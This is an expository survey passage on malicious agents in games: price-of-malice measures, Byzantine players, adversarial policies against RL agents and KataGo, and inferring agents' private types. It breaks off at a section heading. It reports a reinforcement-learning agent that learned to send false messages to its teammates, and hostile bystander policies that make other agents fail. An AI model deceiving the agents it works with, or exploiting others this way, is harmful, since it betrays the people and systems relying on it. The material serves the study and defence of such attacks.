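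The shape of the network can matter more than the number of liars. Suppose the same 100 computers form a star, with 99 outer computers connected only to a central hub. If the hub is protected, every outer computer is alone in its group and has no reason to buy protection. A single liar at the hub then exposes all 99 to certain infection, for a total cost of 990. The worst equilibrium without liars again costs 100, so the price of malice for one liar is 9.9.

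The two prices need different remedies. Moscibroda and colleagues suggest taxes or payments where the price of anarchy is high, because selfish players respond to them. Malicious players don't respond to these incentives, so the system's operators have to keep them out or limit the damage they can do. Network design can also help. In the model from *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (2018), a suitable design removes all the inefficiency caused by letting nodes choose their own protection, even when some nodes are Byzantine.

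A malicious player might aim to disrupt the system rather than raise costs. Moscibroda and colleagues also consider liars that keep switching their announcements between "protected" and "unprotected", so that their neighbours keep buying and dropping protection. One such liar can prevent some networks, including simple chains, from ever settling. Two can do this on any network, although a network in which every computer connects to every other can withstand one.

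### When fear of malice helps

The liar on the line does so much damage because nobody suspects it. If the owners know there is one liar but not where it is, and each wants to limit its own worst-case loss, an owner in a group of 10 has to consider that a neighbouring "protected" computer may be the liar. The owner's group would then have 21 computers.

Smaller groups would satisfy these cautious owners. If 19 computers claim protection and divide the rest into groups that alternate between 4 and 5 members, one liar can join two neighbouring groups into one of at most 4 + 5 + 1 = 10. Every owner's worst-case expected loss is then at most 1.0, so nobody has a reason to change. With the liar in place, the honest owners pay 59.8 in total, compared with 100 in the worst equilibrium of the purely selfish network. If the rumour of a liar is false, they pay 55.9.

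The cautious owners may settle on a worse arrangement than this one, but none expects to pay more than 1, because protection is always available at that price. The 99 honest owners therefore pay at most 99 in total, and the price of malice is below 1. The owners still act selfishly, but fear makes them buy protection that also benefits their neighbours.

Moscibroda and colleagues call this effect the fear factor and define it as 1 divided by the price of malice. Their theorem for grids limits the benefit by showing that the price of malice cannot fall below √π/48, or about 0.04, but it does not show that the price ever gets near that value. The benefit disappears when owners suspect n/L or more liars (10 in this example), because every honest owner then buys protection and pays 1, the same as in the worst selfish equilibrium.

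### Malicious drivers

In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and each resource becomes slower as more players use it. In *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games*, Gairing (2008) studies the case where players know the probability that each player is malicious, but not which players actually are. A selfish player tries to minimise its own delay, while a malicious one tries to maximise the average delay of the selfish players.

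Gairing's results depend mainly on Δ, the expected number of malicious players. When delays grow linearly with traffic and all players are equally likely to be malicious, the worst-case ratio of equilibrium delay to optimal delay is at least Δ + 2 and at most Δ + (3 + √(5 + 4Δ))/2. Without malicious players, this ratio is 5/2. Dividing by 5/2 puts the price of malice between 1.2 and 1.6 for one expected malicious player, and between 2.8 and 3.6 for five.

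Malicious types can also help here without making anyone more careful. In Gairing's example, three drivers each choose between a short route of two roads and a long route of three. The delay on each road equals the number of drivers on it. If all three take their short routes, they share no roads and each has a delay of 2. If all three take their long routes, each driver has one road alone and shares each of the other two with one other driver, for a delay of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. If only one driver switched to the short route, that driver would share one road with one other driver and the second road with both, for a delay of 2 + 3 = 5. Nobody gains by switching, so everyone taking the long route is an equilibrium, even though it is worse for all three.

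Now suppose each driver is malicious with probability 5%, and a malicious driver occupies every road at once, as a denial-of-service attack might flood every link. The extra traffic adds more delay to the long route, which has more roads. When the other selfish drivers take their long routes, the expected delay is 5.2 on the long route and 5.05 on the short one, so drivers switch. In the only equilibrium that remains, all selfish drivers take their short routes, with an expected delay of 2.2. Gairing proves that malicious types cannot improve the worst equilibrium in such games by more than a factor of 5/2.

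These games may have no equilibrium in which every player makes a definite choice. Selfish players want to avoid crowded roads, while malicious players want to crowd the roads that selfish players use. Gairing shows that even deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for all large games.

### Differing definitions of the damage

*The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games* (Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan, 2009) analyses traffic travelling from one place to another over parallel roads. A malicious player controls a fraction α of the traffic, and a planner controls the rest and tries to minimise the total delay of that remaining traffic. If delays are linear, one of the malicious player's best strategies is to route its traffic exactly as selfish drivers would. An observer who saw only the traffic could not distinguish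 a malicious player using this strategy from selfish drivers.

The result depends on the road layout. If one extra route runs through all the parallel roads in turn, the malicious player does best by sending all its traffic along that route. The planner's cost can then grow in proportion to the number of roads, and the detour is easy to notice.

Chakrabarty and colleagues call their measure the "cost of malice" because "price of malice" already has two definitions. One of them, from Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou, is a rate of change instead of a ratio.

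| Measure | What it compares | Value if malice makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Price of malice (Moscibroda and colleagues) | Cost of the worst equilibrium with b malicious players and with none | 1 |
| Price of malice (Gairing) | The same kind of ratio, using selfish players' average delay and an expected number of malicious players | 1 |
| Price of malice (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou) | Deterioration in selfish players' total performance per unit of malicious traffic | 0 |
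| Cost of malice (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | A planner's cost against a malicious player and its share of the optimum | 1 |

A value of 0.5 therefore means that malice helps under the first definition and hurts under the third. The choice of baseline matters even when all the measures are ratios. Suppose drivers choose between two roads, one with a constant delay of 1 and the other with a delay equal to the share of traffic on it. If all drivers are selfish, they all take the second road and each has a delay of 1. If half the traffic turns malicious and also takes the second road, the selfish half still has a delay of 1, so the ratio of average delays is 1 and malice appears harmless.

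A planner would have divided the traffic equally between the roads, for an average delay of 0.75, so half of the traffic would have had a total delay of 0.375. With the malicious half on the second road, the lowest total delay the planner can achieve for the other half is 0.4375. The cost of malice is the ratio of these two totals, about 1.17. Malice does no additional damage to selfish drivers, because their own choices had already made the second road as slow as the first. A defender who compares figures from different papers needs to check whether the baseline is a selfish system or a well-run one.

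### Spiteful bidders

The malicious players in these models don't care about their own costs, but a spiteful bidder may care about its own payoff. The formula from the first section gives that payoff a weight of 1 − α and its rivals' losses a weight of α.

In a variant of the earlier second-price auction, the slot is still worth 6 cents to B, but B doesn't know whether it is worth 8 or 10 cents to A, with each equally likely. A bids its true value. B can bid just under 8 to raise the price A pays without any risk of winning. It could also bid just under 10, which would take away nearly all of A's profit if A's value is 10, but if A's value is 8, B would win the slot at a loss of 2 cents.

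B's expected score is about −α for the safe bid and −(1 − α) for the risky one, so B takes the risk only if α is above 1/2. If an accidental win cost B 4 cents instead of 2, that threshold would rise to 2/3. An auction designer can therefore discourage a moderately spiteful bidder by making accidental wins more expensive. This doesn't work against a completely malicious bidder, with α = 1, because it ignores its own losses.

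### Tolerating a few players with any goal

A designer who can't rely on penalties could look for policies that protect everyone else regardless of what a few players want. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, developed this approach in a 2006 paper with the same title as Halpern's talk. It combines two requirements, which later papers state more fully. A set of policies is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating together. It is t-immune if no group of up to t players can lower anyone else's payoff. In the notation of *Gamu Blue* (2024), t-immunity requires that, for every group T of at most t players and every player i outside it,

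U_i(T deviates in any way, the others do not) ≥ U_i(nobody deviates),

where U_i is player i's payoff. A (k,t)-robust equilibrium meets both requirements. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) uses a strong version, in which coalitions of up to k must have nothing to gain no matter what the t players do.

Immunity places no condition on what the t players want, so it covers saboteurs, players who take bribes and machines that have broken down. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) justifies this breadth on the grounds that seemingly irrational behaviour often comes from unexpected goals. It also warns that an ordinary equilibrium is only (1,0)-robust, and that a robust equilibrium need not exist for other values of k and t.

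In the line of 100 computers, no equilibrium is 1-immune, at least if owners don't randomise. The owner of a protected computer next to an unprotected one can always harm that neighbour by dropping protection, so the only 1-immune arrangements are those where everyone is protected or nobody is. Neither is an equilibrium. If everyone is protected, an owner who drops protection saves 1 and expects to lose only 0.1. If nobody is protected, each owner expects to lose 10 and would rather buy protection.

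*Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) relaxes immunity by allowing each of the other players to lose up to r. On the original line, one liar can make another owner worse off by up to 1.1, the difference between 2.1 and 1.0. In the cautious arrangement, with groups of 4 and 5, the maximum loss is 0.6. A designer can use r to compare arrangements even when full immunity cannot be achieved.

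However, immunity protects only payoffs. In the previous section's game with types A and B, the best single-round policy reveals the player's type, but it still passes the immunity test because the opponent can't lower the player's average payoff. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) requires immunity to hold even if the t players share their private types with each other. They must not be able to use this information to lower someone's payoff, but the loss of secrecy doesn't itself count as harm. An attacker can also steer others towards a target policy without violating immunity if it compensates them for following it.

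### Choosing when some of the options are false

*Byzantine Game Theory* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) applies the Byzantine setting to a selection problem. An organiser has to choose some of n agents, each of whom reports a value, but up to t of them are Byzantine and actually worth nothing. The Byzantine agents might be applicants to a chess team who exaggerate their skill, or bidders who win perishable goods and then don't pay.

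In their introductory puzzle, four boxes are labelled 8, 7, 5 and 4, and a player may open one. One box is empty, and each of the others contains the amount on its label. Any fixed choice could yield nothing, so the player should randomise. Tossing a fair coin between the boxes marked 8 and 7 guarantees an average of at least 3.5. The best policy opens the boxes marked 8, 7 and 5 with probabilities 35/131, 40/131 and 56/131, and never opens the box marked 4. Each of the three then contributes 280/131, or about 2.14, to the expected amount unless it is empty, so the player can expect at least 4.27. Including the box marked 4 would lower this guarantee to about 4.18.

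Constantinescu and Wattenhofer give fast algorithms that find the best random choice for any number of boxes and selections. Their adversary chooses the empty boxes to hurt the organiser as much as possible, so the guarantee holds whatever the reason a box is empty. Like immunity, this guarantee protects only the organiser's payoff. Under the best policy, the organiser opens the box marked 5 about 43% of the time and the box marked 8 about 27%. An impostor who wants a place on the team for its own sake, perhaps to hear what the other members discuss, would therefore have a better chance behind the 5.

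## When does trying to win become an attack?

In many published attacks on learning agents, the attacker is simply trying to win within the rules of the game. It trains an adversarial policy, which uses ordinary moves in the shared environment to make one particular victim fail. In a zero-sum game, making the victim fail is the same as winning, so it isn't obvious why this counts as an attack rather than good play.

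### Training against an opponent that never changes

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) demonstrated such policies with simulated robots. The victims had learned by self-play, in which agents practise against earlier versions of their opponents. This should make them hard to beat, because each agent must cope with the tricks its opponent discovers.

The attacker controls only the victim's opponent. It can't tamper with the victim's sensors or inspect its neural network, but it can play as many practice games as it likes. The victim's policy stays fixed throughout. Gleave and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that engineers normally test a safety-critical system and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce new faults.

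With a fixed victim, as in McMahan and colleagues' model, the attacker faces a single-agent problem. The victim always draws its action v from the same policy π, so the attacker can treat v as part of the environment, like the weather:

next state = T(s, a, v), with v drawn from π(s),

where T is the game's rule for the next state, s is the current state and a is the attacker's action. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can find a good policy for the attacker without knowing π.

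Rock-paper-scissors shows what this kind of training produces. Suppose a victim plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The best reply is to play paper every time, which earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per round on average, even though the same policy would lose every round to an opponent who always played scissors. If the victim played its equilibrium policy, with each move a third of the time, no opponent could gain anything on average. An attacker's success in a zero-sum game therefore shows that the victim's policy has a weakness, and the size of the gain is a lower limit on how serious that weakness is.

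### A blocker that lies down

Gleave and colleagues ran their tests in four games. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out, and the other two are sumo contests, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants". The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the victims, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

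In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. It never stood up but lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. Opponents that lay limp or moved at random each won less than 1% of games, so it was the particular positions the adversary had found that made the runner fail, not just any strange behavior.

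To test this explanation, Gleave and colleagues replaced the victim's observation of its opponent's position with a fixed value from a typical start of the game. They left the opponents unchanged.

| Blocker in You Shall Not Pass | Blocker's win rate, runner can see it | Blocker's win rate, runner's view masked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The runner did worse, as expected, when it couldn't see an ordinary blocker, but it became almost unbeatable when it couldn't see the adversary. The adversary was therefore winning by influencing what the runner saw, and it could barely block a runner that couldn't see it.

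The method worked less well in sumo, where a player that falls over loses. Against humanoids, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, less often than ordinary opponents. It did poorly against ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of what they observe, since a humanoid opponent contributes 24 numbers to the victim's observations and an ant only 15. The comparison is weak evidence, because a four-legged body is presumably harder to topple.

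Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary could no longer play well against ordinary opponents. One retrained against both did better, although the ordinary blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners in the same way, and these won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversaries also lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues considered this some progress, because the retrained runner no longer fell without contact.

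### Go programs after the attack

The best-known adversarial policies play Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, one early attack exploited KataGo's decisions to pass, and the researchers could block it with a hand-written rule. The main attack, which they call cyclic, leads KataGo to form a large circular group of stones and then let the opponent capture it. This adversary won all 1,000 games in one test.

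The adversaries' wins had little to do with general strength at Go. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) notes that these adversaries do badly against ordinary Go enthusiasts. But the weakness in the programs was real, since one of Wang's co-authors learned to play the cyclic attack by hand and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

Go should be one of the easier places to remove such a weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves each turn, that the game is zero-sum, and that the defenders already knew which attack to prepare for. Playing well against attackers also doesn't require playing worse against everyone else. KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to the program's training data, and researchers kept training new adversaries against the updated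 networks. They also built their own defended version by alternating between training the adversary and training the victim. The results of these tests depend on the amount of look-ahead search, which researchers measure in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

| KataGo version | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 network | Original cyclic | No search | 6% |
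| December 2023 network | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 network | Further retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Researchers' own defended version | New cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Researchers' own defended version | New cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |

The results for May and December 2023 come from *Adversarial policies in Go*. The result for May 2024 comes from the longer 2024 version of Tseng and colleagues' paper, and those for the researchers' own version come from *Iterated adversarial training*. Each network faced a different adversary, so the rise from 27% to 56% does not mean that the later network was weaker.

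The retrained programs easily beat the attack they had prepared for but lost many games to its successors. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, a design first developed for images. *Beyond the Board* reports that the original attack still worked against it at low levels of search, and a retrained one worked at superhuman levels. None of the three defences Tseng and colleagues tested withstood an attacker that could adapt to it. The defences did make the attacks harder. The newer adversaries won less often than the original had against an unprepared program, and extra search sometimes helped a great deal.

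### Adding the victim's loss to the goal

All the adversaries so far wanted only to win. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, changed the goal. Their attacker maximises

its own expected reward − the victim's expected reward.

This is twice the spiteful bidder's formula from the first section with α = 1/2. The best policy is therefore the same as before in a strictly zero-sum game, but it can differ in other games.

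As in league football, the scoring of draws can create such a difference. Suppose each player receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw. A player with a 10% chance of winning a fight and a 90% chance of losing it expects −0.8 from fighting. If it cares only about its own reward, it should fight, because a draw gives it −1. An attacker with Guo and colleagues' goal subtracts its opponent's reward from its own. For this attacker, fighting is worth −0.8 − 0.8 = −1.6 and a draw is worth −1 − (−1) = 0, so it should take the draw.

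Their adversary did something similar in the ant version of sumo. Under their rules, a game was a draw if a player fell out of the arena without touching its opponent, so the adversary learned to jump out and avoided defeat in about 88% of games. Masking the victim's view made almost no difference, because the trick does not depend on what the victim sees.

The new goal made the largest difference in the strategy game StarCraft II, where the adversary won 98% of games, compared with 31% for one trained with Gleave and colleagues' method. StarCraft agents can also earn rewards during play, such as for collecting resources, and one player's income does little to reduce the other's. An agent that maximises only its own reward can therefore do well without hindering its opponent. Guo and colleagues' method needs more information, though, because the attacker has to know the victim's rewards during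 the game.

The adversary's goal also affected how well retraining worked as a defence. A StarCraft agent retrained against Guo and colleagues' adversary won or drew 89% of games against it, and 99% against the adversary whose only goal was to win. An agent retrained against the win-only adversary won or drew only 4% of games against Guo and colleagues' adversary. These tests used existing adversaries, so they don't show how the retrained agents would fare against new ones.

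SUB-PLAY goes further and defines the attacker's goal as reducing the victims' performance as much as possible. The victims are a team of predators, and the attacker controls the prey they chase but can't always see the predators. The attacker trains a separate policy for each number of predators it might see, lets these policies share some of their training experience, and switches between them during play. On average, this reduced the predators' performance to between 52% and 59% of its normal level, depending on what limited the attacker's view.

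"Normal" here means the predators' results against prey that move at a fixed speed and change direction only after a collision, so almost any prey that learned to run away would look like an effective attacker. Prey that learned by self-play are a more informative comparison. SUB-PLAY outperformed them in nearly every test, which suggests that training against these particular predators made a difference.

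In one of the two environments, prey also earn rewards for staying near food. The attacker's prey ignored the food and fled to the edges of the map. They seem to have given up reward to hurt the predators, but prey that cared only about their own reward might also flee if being caught lost them more reward than staying near food earned them.

### Misleading messages for private gain

An agent may also harm others when its goal doesn't include their losses. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of agents to coordinate by sending each other messages about what they observe. In one task, six agents explore a grid and earn a reward for each cell that no agent has visited. In another, sixteen agents have to reach separate destinations without occupying the same cell.

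Once a team had learned to cooperate, Blumenkamp and Prorok froze its policies and replaced one member with an agent that maximised only its own reward. This agent learned to send false information. To show this, they trained a separate network on cooperative agents' messages to reconstruct what the sender had seen. The network did this well for cooperative agents, but its reconstructions from the selfish agent's messages didn't match what that agent had seen.

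Blumenkamp and Prorok also tested a selfish agent that could not send messages. The difference between the results with and without messages shows how the messages affected each side. Multiplying the average loss per teammate by the number of teammates gives the team's total loss.

| Task | Selfish agent's reward, silent | Selfish agent's reward, with messages | Its gain | Teammates' total loss |
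|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a grid | 45.5 | 103.7 | 58.2 | 65.0 |
| Exploring one side of a divided grid | 27.6 | 90.9 | 63.3 | 63.5 |
| Reaching destinations | 17.8 | 37.7 | 19.9 | 286.5 |

In the exploration tasks, the selfish agent gained about as much as its teammates lost, because they could no longer claim any cell it visited first. When the agents had to reach destinations, the teammates lost about fourteen times as much as the selfish agent gained by lying, though the exact ratio is uncertain because results varied widely between runs. The selfish agent had no reason to limit the damage to its teammates, because it gave no weight to their losses.

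Blumenkamp and Prorok describe selfish agents as "not necessarily adversarial by design". When they put the selfish agent in a separate area, where it didn't compete with the team for cells, the ability to send messages made no difference to the results. The harm also depended on the team's training being frozen. When the teammates could resume training, they recovered nearly all their losses, and the selfish agent's reward in the first exploration task fell from 103.7 to 32.9.

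### Bystanders that make others fail

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed the attacker from the contest. The attackers are third parties in the same environment, such as neutral soldiers near a StarCraft battle or other cars on a motorway. They don't fight the victims or take part in their task, and can affect them only through the shared surroundings.

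A bystander has no natural reward for making others fail, and it may not know the victims' rewards. Peng and colleagues therefore built a reward from visible signs that the victims are likely to fail. In their main design, these signs are damage to the victims and delays to their task, and the attacker chooses the weight of each.

The bystanders also see only part of the environment during play. At the end, they receive a large reward if the victims failed and nothing if the victims succeeded. A neural network that processes sequences then learns to divide this final reward among the individual steps, based on what the bystanders could see at the time, so that they can estimate which of their actions helped.

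| Scenario | Victims' success without attack | Victims' success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one soldier on each side | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, eight soldiers on each side | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, mixed armies of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway, three victim cars | 100% | 12% |
| Road junction, one victim car | 72% | 28% |

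The StarCraft victims had trained among third parties that moved at random, so they had never encountered one that acted with a purpose. In one StarCraft scenario, retraining victims against the attack raised their success rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered their success rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. With a defence designed for two-player games, the single soldier won 82% of the time, but this fell to 38% after the attackers retrained with a different density of adversaries.

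The driving results are harder to interpret than those from Go. Each driving scenario had three hostile cars, compared with three victims on the motorway and one at the junction. Even a perfect driver may arrive late if several cars box it in. Gleave and colleagues had chosen zero-sum games partly because an opponent may be able to exploit even the best policy in a collaborative activity such as driving. A high failure rate on the road therefore doesn't prove that the victim made a mistake, as it would if an equilibrium policy guaranteed the victim success.

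### Three ways to draw the line

These cases suggest three possible tests for an attack. The first is whether the agent's final aim could be some participant's reward, as in the first section. The second is whether the agent trained against one particular victim that couldn't respond. The third is whether the agent gives up some of its own reward to make the victim fail. The table also includes the malicious bidder from the first section.

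| Agent | Attack by goal? | Attack by training method? | Attack by cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play opponent | No | No | No |
| Gleave and colleagues' blocker | No | Yes | No |
| Cyclic adversary in Go | No | Yes | No |
| Guo and colleagues' ant | Partly | Yes | Hardly |
| SUB-PLAY prey that ignore food | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Selfish agent that sends false messages | No | Yes | No |
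| Hostile bystanders | Yes | Yes | Only if they had a task of their own |
| Malicious bidder | Yes | No | No |

The training method is the broadest of the three tests. It covers every adversarial policy here, but it would also cover a boxer who studies recordings of the next opponent. Gleave and colleagues even recommend adversarial policies to developers for finding faults in their own agents. The method does indicate how long the harm may last. Blumenkamp and Prorok's lying agent lost its advantage when its teammates could learn again, and Ma and colleagues suggest that defenders update their policies regularly for a similar reason.

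A narrower definition would count agents as attackers only if they win by provoking mistakes. This is close to Standen and colleagues' definition of an attack, and the masking experiment offers a way to check for it. By this standard, the blocker that made the runner fall without contact was an attacker. Its successors, which tripped the runner, are harder to classify because getting in a runner's way is a blocker's job. Yet both kinds of blocker came from the same training method and had the same goal.

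One advantage of testing for sacrifice is that an outsider can sometimes observe it. A footballer who throws a match gives up points, which may reveal the bribe or bet behind it. But an attacker can do harm without sacrificing anything, as the malicious bidder does, since it loses the auction either way. Guo and colleagues' ant won about as often as one trained only to win, so it gave up little by drawing. Nor does the test work for a bystander with no reward in the game to give up.

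The goal is the most useful of these criteria for separating attackers from competitors. The blocker and the cyclic Go player are competitors by this criterion, however strange their play, because any participant in those games could want to win. The selfish agent that sends false messages is also a competitor, even though the total harm it causes is greater than its own gain. Guo and colleagues' ant comes closer to malice the more it values the victim's loss separately from its own reward.

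But the reward used in training is not always the attacker's final aim. A sports team and a saboteur who wants to discredit a robot's manufacturer could train the same blocker, with the same reward for stopping the runner. The team wants to win the match, whereas the saboteur wants people to see the robot fall and doesn't care whether it falls before or after crossing the line. Peng and colleagues describe an attacker who makes one brand's self-driving cars crash to gain a commercial advantage. That attacker competes in the car market, but its goal on the road is to cause crashes, which is not part of any driver's reward.

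## How can play reveal a private attribute?

An attacker that wants to learn a player's private type can watch the player's moves and work out how likely each type was to make them.

### What repeated moves give away

In the two-type game described earlier, a player can hide its type partially. Suppose type A plays H with probability 0.75, type B plays H with probability 0.25, and an observer thinks at first that the types are equally likely. After each move, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

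new odds for A = old odds × (probability that A makes this move) / (probability that B makes this move).

Each H multiplies the odds by 3, and each T divides them by 3. After four H's and one T in five independent rounds, the odds are 3⁴/3 = 27 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of about 96%.

Other records are less clear, and some point to the wrong type. The next table averages over all of them.

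| Rounds observed | Accuracy of the observer's best guess | Leakage in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.61 |
| 11 | 97% | 0.86 |

The secret contains 1 bit of information, so a policy that reveals less than a fifth of it in one round will have revealed most of it after eleven rounds.

The player can buy time by making the types behave more alike. If type A plays H with probability 1/2 + d and type B with probability 1/2 − d, the base-2 logarithm of the odds moves towards the true type by an average of

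2d × log₂((1/2 + d)/(1/2 − d))

per round. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to 6.6 on this scale. The observer needs about 8 rounds to get there when d is 0.25, 57 when d is 0.1, and 229 when d is 0.05. Reducing d to a fifth therefore makes the observer wait about 27 times as long, but it also reduces the extra payoff the player earns in each round to a fifth.

These figures assume that the player makes a new random draw for each move. It could instead toss a private coin once, before the first round, to decide whether to swap H and T in every round. Even a long record of its moves would then reveal nothing about its type, but its average payoff would fall to 0.75, the same as under the earlier policy of complete secrecy.

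### Inferring ability, preferences and beliefs

The observer also has to know how each type would play. Mantik, Dann and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Goal Recognition*, learn this by training a policy for every combination of traits they want to distinguish. They then watch an agent, without interacting with it, and use Bayes' rule to work out which policy best explains its actions. The method is meant to help agents understand one another, but a spy could also use it.

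In the first experiment, an agent has to collect one of two gems. It can reach each gem by a short path past a monster or by a longer, safe path. A low-ability agent gets past the monster half the time, and a high-ability agent about 90% of the time. Mantik and colleagues compared an observer that infers both goal and ability with two observers that infer only the goal and assume a fixed ability. The next table shows the average probability that each observer gave to the correct gem over 1,000 runs. The figures for the observer that infers both are sums over the two ability levels.

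| Observer | Agent of low ability | Agent of high ability |
|---|---|---|
| Infers goal and ability | 81% | 50% |
| Assumes low ability | 90% | 30% |
| Assumes high ability | 24% | 64% |

An observer that wrongly assumes an agent is unskilled favours the wrong gem as the agent's destination by more than two to one. When a skilled agent takes the short path past a monster, the observer mistakes it for an unskilled agent heading somewhere else. More observation doesn't necessarily correct this error, because an observer using Bayes' rule will keep favouring whichever of its candidate policies fits best, even if all of them are wrong.

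Mantik and colleagues conclude that inferring ability improves goal recognition, and it does protect against the worst errors. But when the agent has high ability, the observer that infers both traits does no better than chance at identifying the gem. It gives the correct combination of gem and ability the highest probability, 39%, but the two combinations with the wrong gem add up to 50%.

The other experiments use a crafting game in which agents gather materials and make objects over 100 time steps. In one of them, agents value cloth and sticks in five different proportions, from 0.1 for cloth and 0.9 for sticks to the reverse. The observer identified strong and balanced preferences within about 30 steps. It at first mistook weak preferences for strong ones, because agents with either kind went for their favourite item first. It corrected itself only around step 50, so a spy who left early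 would have been confident in the wrong answer about these agents.

Another experiment tested whether the observer could tell what an agent believes. Some agents could distinguish wood from grass, and others could not. The observer soon recognised the agents that couldn't tell the materials apart. It also favoured one account of which material was valuable, although these agents' behaviour should have contained no such information. Mantik and colleagues attribute this to small accidental differences between the trained policies. Such differences can help an attacker identify which policy it is watching, but mislead one trying to infer what the agent believes.

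The observer had an advantage because the policies it used were trained with the same kind of algorithm as the agents it watched. To cover more preferences, Mantik and colleagues trained one network that takes the preference as an input, and used it to choose among nine weightings. It did well on agents trained in the same way. It did slightly worse on agents trained separately, especially those with weak preferences, but the correct weighting was still among its top three.

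### Paying for information

An observer who only watches has to wait for revealing situations to occur. An attacker who takes part can create them. Let θ be the private type and R the record of everything the attacker sees, including its own moves. The attacker's goal is to maximise the mutual information

I(θ; R) = H(θ) − H(θ | R),

where H(θ) is the attacker's uncertainty about the type in bits before the game, and H(θ | R) is its average remaining uncertainty afterwards. The leakage figures in the first table are mutual information for an attacker who can't influence the record. An active attacker chooses its own policy to make I(θ; R) as large as possible, and may accept a worse score in the game to do so.

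In the earlier second-price auction with an uncertain rival, the slot is worth 6 cents to B and either 8 or 10 cents to A, which bids truthfully. If B bids 6, A wins in either case, and B learns nothing new. B has two ways to find out the value:

| B's bid | What happens if A's value is 8 | What happens if A's value is 10 | B's average loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cents | A wins | A wins | 0 | 0 bits |
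| 9 cents | B wins and pays 8 | A wins | 1 cent | 1 bit |
| 11 cents | B wins and pays 8 | B wins and pays 10 | 3 cents | 1 bit |

A bid of 9 reveals as much as a bid of 11 at a third of the cost. An attacker that cares about both information and money could maximise I(θ; R) − c × (expected loss), where c is the number of bits it would give up to save 1 cent. It would bid 9 if c is below 1 and otherwise choose to learn nothing.

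B's bid of 9 doesn't prove that B is a spy. A malicious bidder might make the same bid to raise the price A pays. A competitor might also make it if knowing A's value would earn it more than 1 cent in later auctions. The defender can see from the bid that B risked a loss, but not what B expected to gain.

### Taxes as questions

Someone who sets the rules of a game can probe the players' goals without playing. *Boolean Games*, a 2020 conference paper, studies games in which each agent controls some yes-or-no variables and has a goal written as a logical formula. It adds a principal who can control the agents and impose taxes. The paper gives algorithms that use these taxes to infer the agents' goals, whereas earlier research used them to guide agents towards chosen equilibria.

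A small example shows how taxes help reveal an agent's goal. Two agents each control a lamp, and both lamps are on. Agent 2 always wants its own lamp on. Agent 1 might want its own lamp on, or it might only want at least one lamp on. The agents avoid taxes when they can do so and still achieve their goals. Without taxes, both lamps being on is an equilibrium under either goal, so the principal can't learn agent 1's goal by watching. If the principal taxes agent 1 for having its lamp on, agent 1 pays the tax if it wants its own lamp on, but switches the lamp off and relies on agent 2's if it only wants at least one on.

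A tax doesn't always reveal which of two goals an agent has. Suppose agent 1 wants either its own lamp on or both lamps on. Because agent 2's lamp is always on, agent 1 behaves the same way under both goals, whatever the tax. To tell the goals apart, the principal would have to force agent 2's lamp off while taxing agent 1 for keeping its own lamp on. If agent 1 wants both lamps on, it can no longer achieve that, so it switches its lamp off to avoid the tax, but if it cares only about its own lamp, it keeps the lamp on and pays. In general, the principal can distinguish two goals only if it can create a situation in which they lead to different equilibria.

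The same principle limits an ordinary attacker. If two types act the same in every situation the attacker can create, it can't tell them apart, however long it plays. The defender can therefore protect a secret by changing how the agent plays or by limiting the situations an outsider can create.

### Reading a floor plan from a policy

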